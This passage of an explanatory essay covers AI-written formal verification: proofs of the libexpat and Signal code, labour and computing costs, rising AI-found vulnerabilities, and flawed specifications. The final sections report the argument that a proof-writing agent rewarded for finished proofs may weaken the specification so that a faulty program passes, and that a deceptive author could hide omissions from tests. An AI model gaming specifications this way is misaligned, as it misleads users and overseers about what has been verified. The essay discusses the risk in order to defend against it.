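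Claude produced proofs for 239 harnesses. They total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proof for one program of 18,000 machine instructions took about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. This proof is three times as long as the whole seL4 proof in 2009, though it establishes a much simpler property. Nobody needs to read these lines, so their length matters mainly for the computing bill. Lim and colleagues list a lower token cost among the improvements the method still needs. Tokens are the word fragments that models read and write, and AI companies usually charge by the token.

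Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Some bugs appeared only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to generate.

The harness determines which properties of a library a proof establishes. Some harnesses compress their input, decompress it and crash if the result differs from the original, so a proof that they never crash also shows that compression loses no data. In separate work, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for the zlib compression format follows the format's published standard, a much stronger result than the absence of crashes.

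The theorems cover only single-threaded programs running on RISC-V. Most phones and computers have Arm or x86 processors, so their owners run a different compiled version of each library and have to trust the compiler that produced it. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 30 October 2026) presents a proof, written with the help of frontier models, about a complete x86 program running under Linux. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V but far more common. The 64-megabyte limit matters less, since the team can raise it by regenerating the theorem and repeating the proof.

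### Signal's code, down to the machine instructions

In November 2026, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that had verified the core protections of Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in its compiled code (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*). The proofs cover the secrecy of messages, which a proof that the app never crashes would not establish.

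The agents worked on a small command-line program that uses libsignal, Signal's library, to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. The proofs apply to the program's instructions for 64-bit Arm processors, so they do not depend on a compiler. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), though DeepMind's own summary gives only "over three million".

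They proved that an attacker cannot read or forge messages. They also proved that someone who steals a user's current keys cannot read earlier messages, and that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft. These proofs assume that the attacker has no quantum computer and, as reductions do, that the underlying cryptography is sound. A further proof covers an attacker who records the opening exchange now and gets a quantum computer later. That proof is symbolic, meaning it treats each cryptographic operation as perfect, so it would not reveal a weakness in the operation itself.

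The trusted base includes about 26,000 lines of Lean that define what security means and what each Arm instruction does, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. People can ignore the proof, but they have to get these definitions right. The definitions are more than twice as long as the specification that DEC's VAX kernel would have needed, and a careful reader covering 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read them.

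The researchers also tested whether their specification could detect real mistakes. They put two old bugs back into test versions of the program, and the agents produced machine-checked proofs that each version violated a security theorem. A specification that was too weak might have accepted both versions. The test covered only two bugs, however, and the researchers knew about them in advance.

The proofs leave out much of what a Signal user relies on. They do not cover key generation, and an attacker who can predict someone's keys doesn't need to break the protocol. The proofs also omit the parts of libsignal that the small program doesn't use, and a flaw in the app around the library could still expose messages. The agents also flagged about 1% of the code for people to examine more closely.

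### Twenty person-weeks and twenty person-years

Comparing the labour spent on the Signal work and the seL4 proofs is misleading. Five people did the Signal work in four weeks, or 20 person-weeks. The seL4 proofs, with their specifications and tools, took 20 person-years, or 960 person-weeks at 48 working weeks a year. By these figures, the newer Signal project appears to have needed 1/48 of the labour.

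The seL4 theorem covers everything the kernel does, while the Signal theorems cover only security in one kind of conversation, so the rest of the library could still be wrong. The Signal theorems go further in other ways, since they cover the machine code from the start and include the cryptographic argument.

DeepMind's team also built on a lot of existing work. The seL4 team spent nine of its 20 person-years on libraries and tools, while Lean and its large library of mathematics already existed in 2026. Leaving out those nine person-years lowers the ratio from 48 to about 26. People had also analysed Signal's protocol for years. Bhargavan (2025), in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition*, recalls that from 2023 his company, Cryspen, helped Signal analyse and improve the opening exchange. It then worked on a later part of the protocol from the beginning of its design.

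Finally, person-weeks do not include the cost of computing, but the proof of Fermat's theorem allows a rough estimate. Claude wrote about six billion tokens for that proof's 13 million lines, or around 460 per line. At the same rate, the Signal proof would have taken three billion tokens, which would cost $75,000 at an assumed price of $25 per million. Its 20 person-weeks of labour would cost about $58,000 at the rate of the seL4 project, which spent roughly $2.8 million on 20 person-years. On these figures, the Signal proof would cost about $133,000 in total, or about 1/21 as much as seL4.

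But agents also read large amounts of text, and they may write many failed attempts for every line they keep. If the true computing bill were ten times higher, the total would be about $808,000 and the ratio would fall to 3.5. These figures exclude the cost of developing the models.

A 3.5-fold saving would still be large, and Sergey's estimate of four or five times suggests a similar saving when one expert directs the work. The fall in the specialist labour needed is much better established than any particular ratio of total costs. It matters regardless of that ratio, because money could not quickly buy more specialists. Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs in 2025.

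Models may also make proofs easier to keep up to date. When a program changes, its owner can have a model prove the new version instead of asking a specialist to repair the old proof by hand. The team at Anthropic and Theorem already does this whenever Claude repairs a library.

### Flaws arrive faster than repairs

Models that can write proofs can also search code for weaknesses, and this has made it harder to keep up with patching. By mid-November 2026, people had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities that year, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

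Developers introduced most of these flaws years ago and nobody had noticed them, so finding them gives owners a chance to remove them. Rescorla's calculation also changes, because it depended on how likely an attacker was to find the same flaw. When attackers can run similar models on the same code, they are more likely to find it, so leaving old flaws alone is more dangerous.

VulnCheck found that the share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. That share of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700, so the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total. To safely ignore the other 98.6%, an administrator would have to know in advance which flaws they were.

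Repairs have not kept pace with the discovery of flaws. In an early 2026 update on Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software, Anthropic reported that its Mythos Preview model had flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had carefully assessed 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical.

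An error rate of one in ten would be harmless in a proof, because the checker would catch the errors. Reports of flaws have no general checker, so somebody has to investigate each one, write to the maintainers and wait for a repair. In May, Ticong reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* (2026) that Anthropic regarded these steps as the new bottleneck. By November, Anthropic's public ledger of AI-found flaws marked 217 as fixed, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers, according to a critical review by VulnCheck that Infosecurity Magazine covered in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Only about 4% of these flaws had a confirmed repair. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without telling Anthropic, so the real share could be higher.

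If a language model claims that a certain file crashes a program, anyone can check by opening the file in that program. Logic bugs, in which a program breaks an unwritten rule about how it should behave, are harder to confirm because they rarely cause a crash or any other failure that automated tools detect. For example, a payment program may charge a customer twice and otherwise run normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find such bugs, and the simplest worked best.

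Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that AI-written proofs offer a way out of this race, because an owner who has proved that a kind of flaw is absent does not have to find and fix each instance. Galois sells verification work, so it has a financial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound for flaws that a specification can exclude. A proof of memory safety would not remove the bug in the payment program. Somebody also still has to install the verified version, and installation has always been a large part of the problem with patches.

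### Proofs of the wrong statement

As proofs get easier to produce, mistakes in specifications account for more of the remaining risk. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library for reading data in pieces. The library stores the reader's position and is supposed to return no more data than remains. But it compares each request with the total length of the data instead of the remaining length.

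Suppose the data is 64 bytes long and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first request returns bytes 1 to 40. The second is also for fewer than 64 bytes, so the library copies bytes 41 to 80. The last 16 are past the end of the data, so the program may receive somebody else's data.

The library's fuzz harness opens the data, makes one request for up to 64 bytes and closes it. A single request always starts at the beginning, where the total length and the remaining length are the same. The harness therefore does not crash on any input, and a proof of this is correct. Programmers who see the library described as "verified" may still trigger the bug through ordinary use.

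Lim and colleagues propose a different kind of harness, which uses its input bytes to choose a sequence of calls. It allows any sequence that follows the library's rules, which forbid misuse such as reading after closing. A proof about this harness would cover every program that uses the library properly. They have published harnesses of this kind for 29 libraries. AI agents wrote the first versions, and people checked them. The proofs will be harder, because they must cover arbitrarily long sequences of calls and all the state the library keeps between calls. They will again need the kind of invariant that took the seL4 team so long.

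Other proofs fail because their assumptions can never hold. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from a test of models that translate mathematics into Lean. The test included a deliberately wrong argument that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. One model translated the argument but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became a theorem that Lean would accept. The models that were best at translating correct statements made this kind of error most often.

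In another cited study, an agent wrote Lean versions of graduate-level statements. Lean could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% meant the same as the originals. The 29% that Lean could process but that had a different meaning are dangerous because they look like successes.

A model asked to write a specification for existing code can also describe a different program. When researchers asked Claude to specify Etcd, a system that keeps data consistent across several computers, it produced essentially the specification from the appendix of a well-known paper. The result passed every automatic check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Specifications written by leading models scored nearly 100% for correct syntax but about 46% for agreement with the code. CompCert's proof rules out this kind of error in a compiler, but nobody can prove the same of a language model.

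Some properties that people want cannot be expressed in the specification language at all. In TLA+, a popular language for describing systems with many simultaneous processes, each property describes a single run of the system, so it cannot directly compare two runs, as a proof against timing leaks must. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, welcomes the new interest in such tools but calls it nonsense to expect formal methods to solve every problem with AI-written software.

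Errors outside the specification also persist. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how fuzzing a verified version of zlib exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the unverified software that Lean programs need to run. In October 2025 the makers of SP1 Hypercube, software that proves other programs ran correctly, announced that they were verifying all of its core components. Somebody later found a bug in the system. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026) explains that the proofs had established strong properties, but only for certain parts. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, thinks AI has made formal verification mainstream, but says that hearing a system is "verified" does not fill him with confidence, because people use the word to mean so many different things.

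### Whether a model should write its own specification

AI could also relieve the new bottleneck by writing the specifications. Kleppmann thought models could help by translating between ordinary language and formal statements, and he considered the risk of losing meaning in translation manageable. He also pointed out that writing a specification is much quicker than writing a proof, so people would save time even if AI wrote only the proofs.

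Tolmach and Klaus are more cautious. They argue that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has a reason to weaken the statement when the program is wrong. For the copying function, a model would only have to drop every clause of the specification except the first, which confines writing to the buffer. A function that does nothing would satisfy that clause, and so could one that copies the wrong message. The model could then give its users a valid proof about either program.

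This can also happen with an honest model. If the model misunderstands its task, it may put the same misunderstanding into the specification and the code, and the proof will then confirm that they agree. The System Development Corporation had this problem when its specifiers wrote specifications from finished code.

People can make such failures less likely by separating the job of writing the proof from the job of writing or checking the specification. In the work by Anthropic and Theorem, the library's developers had written the harness, and ordinary software turned it into a theorem, so Claude could not choose what to prove. zlib and ML-KEM have public standards, which anyone can compare with the formal versions. A second model can check the first one's specification for mistakes, although in one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, the models acting as judges missed a quarter of the bad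 specifications.

Specifications can also be tested. One test is to check that some input satisfies the assumptions, because otherwise the theorem is empty. Another is to check whether a faulty program meets the specification. For example, if a copying function that does nothing meets it, a clause is missing. DeepMind's team used a version of this second test when it restored the two old bugs in Signal's code. A developer could do the same with hundreds of deliberately broken programs, which AI can easily write.

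Such tests detect only the omissions that somebody thinks of trying. That is often enough to catch a careless author's omissions, which tend to be ordinary ones that a broad set of tests will hit. But an author who wants to hide something can study the tests and leave out a requirement they do not cover. People therefore still have to read the specification or write it themselves when the code comes from a model that its users do not trust. This takes minutes for a sorting routine, but for Signal it means working through much of those 26,000 lines.
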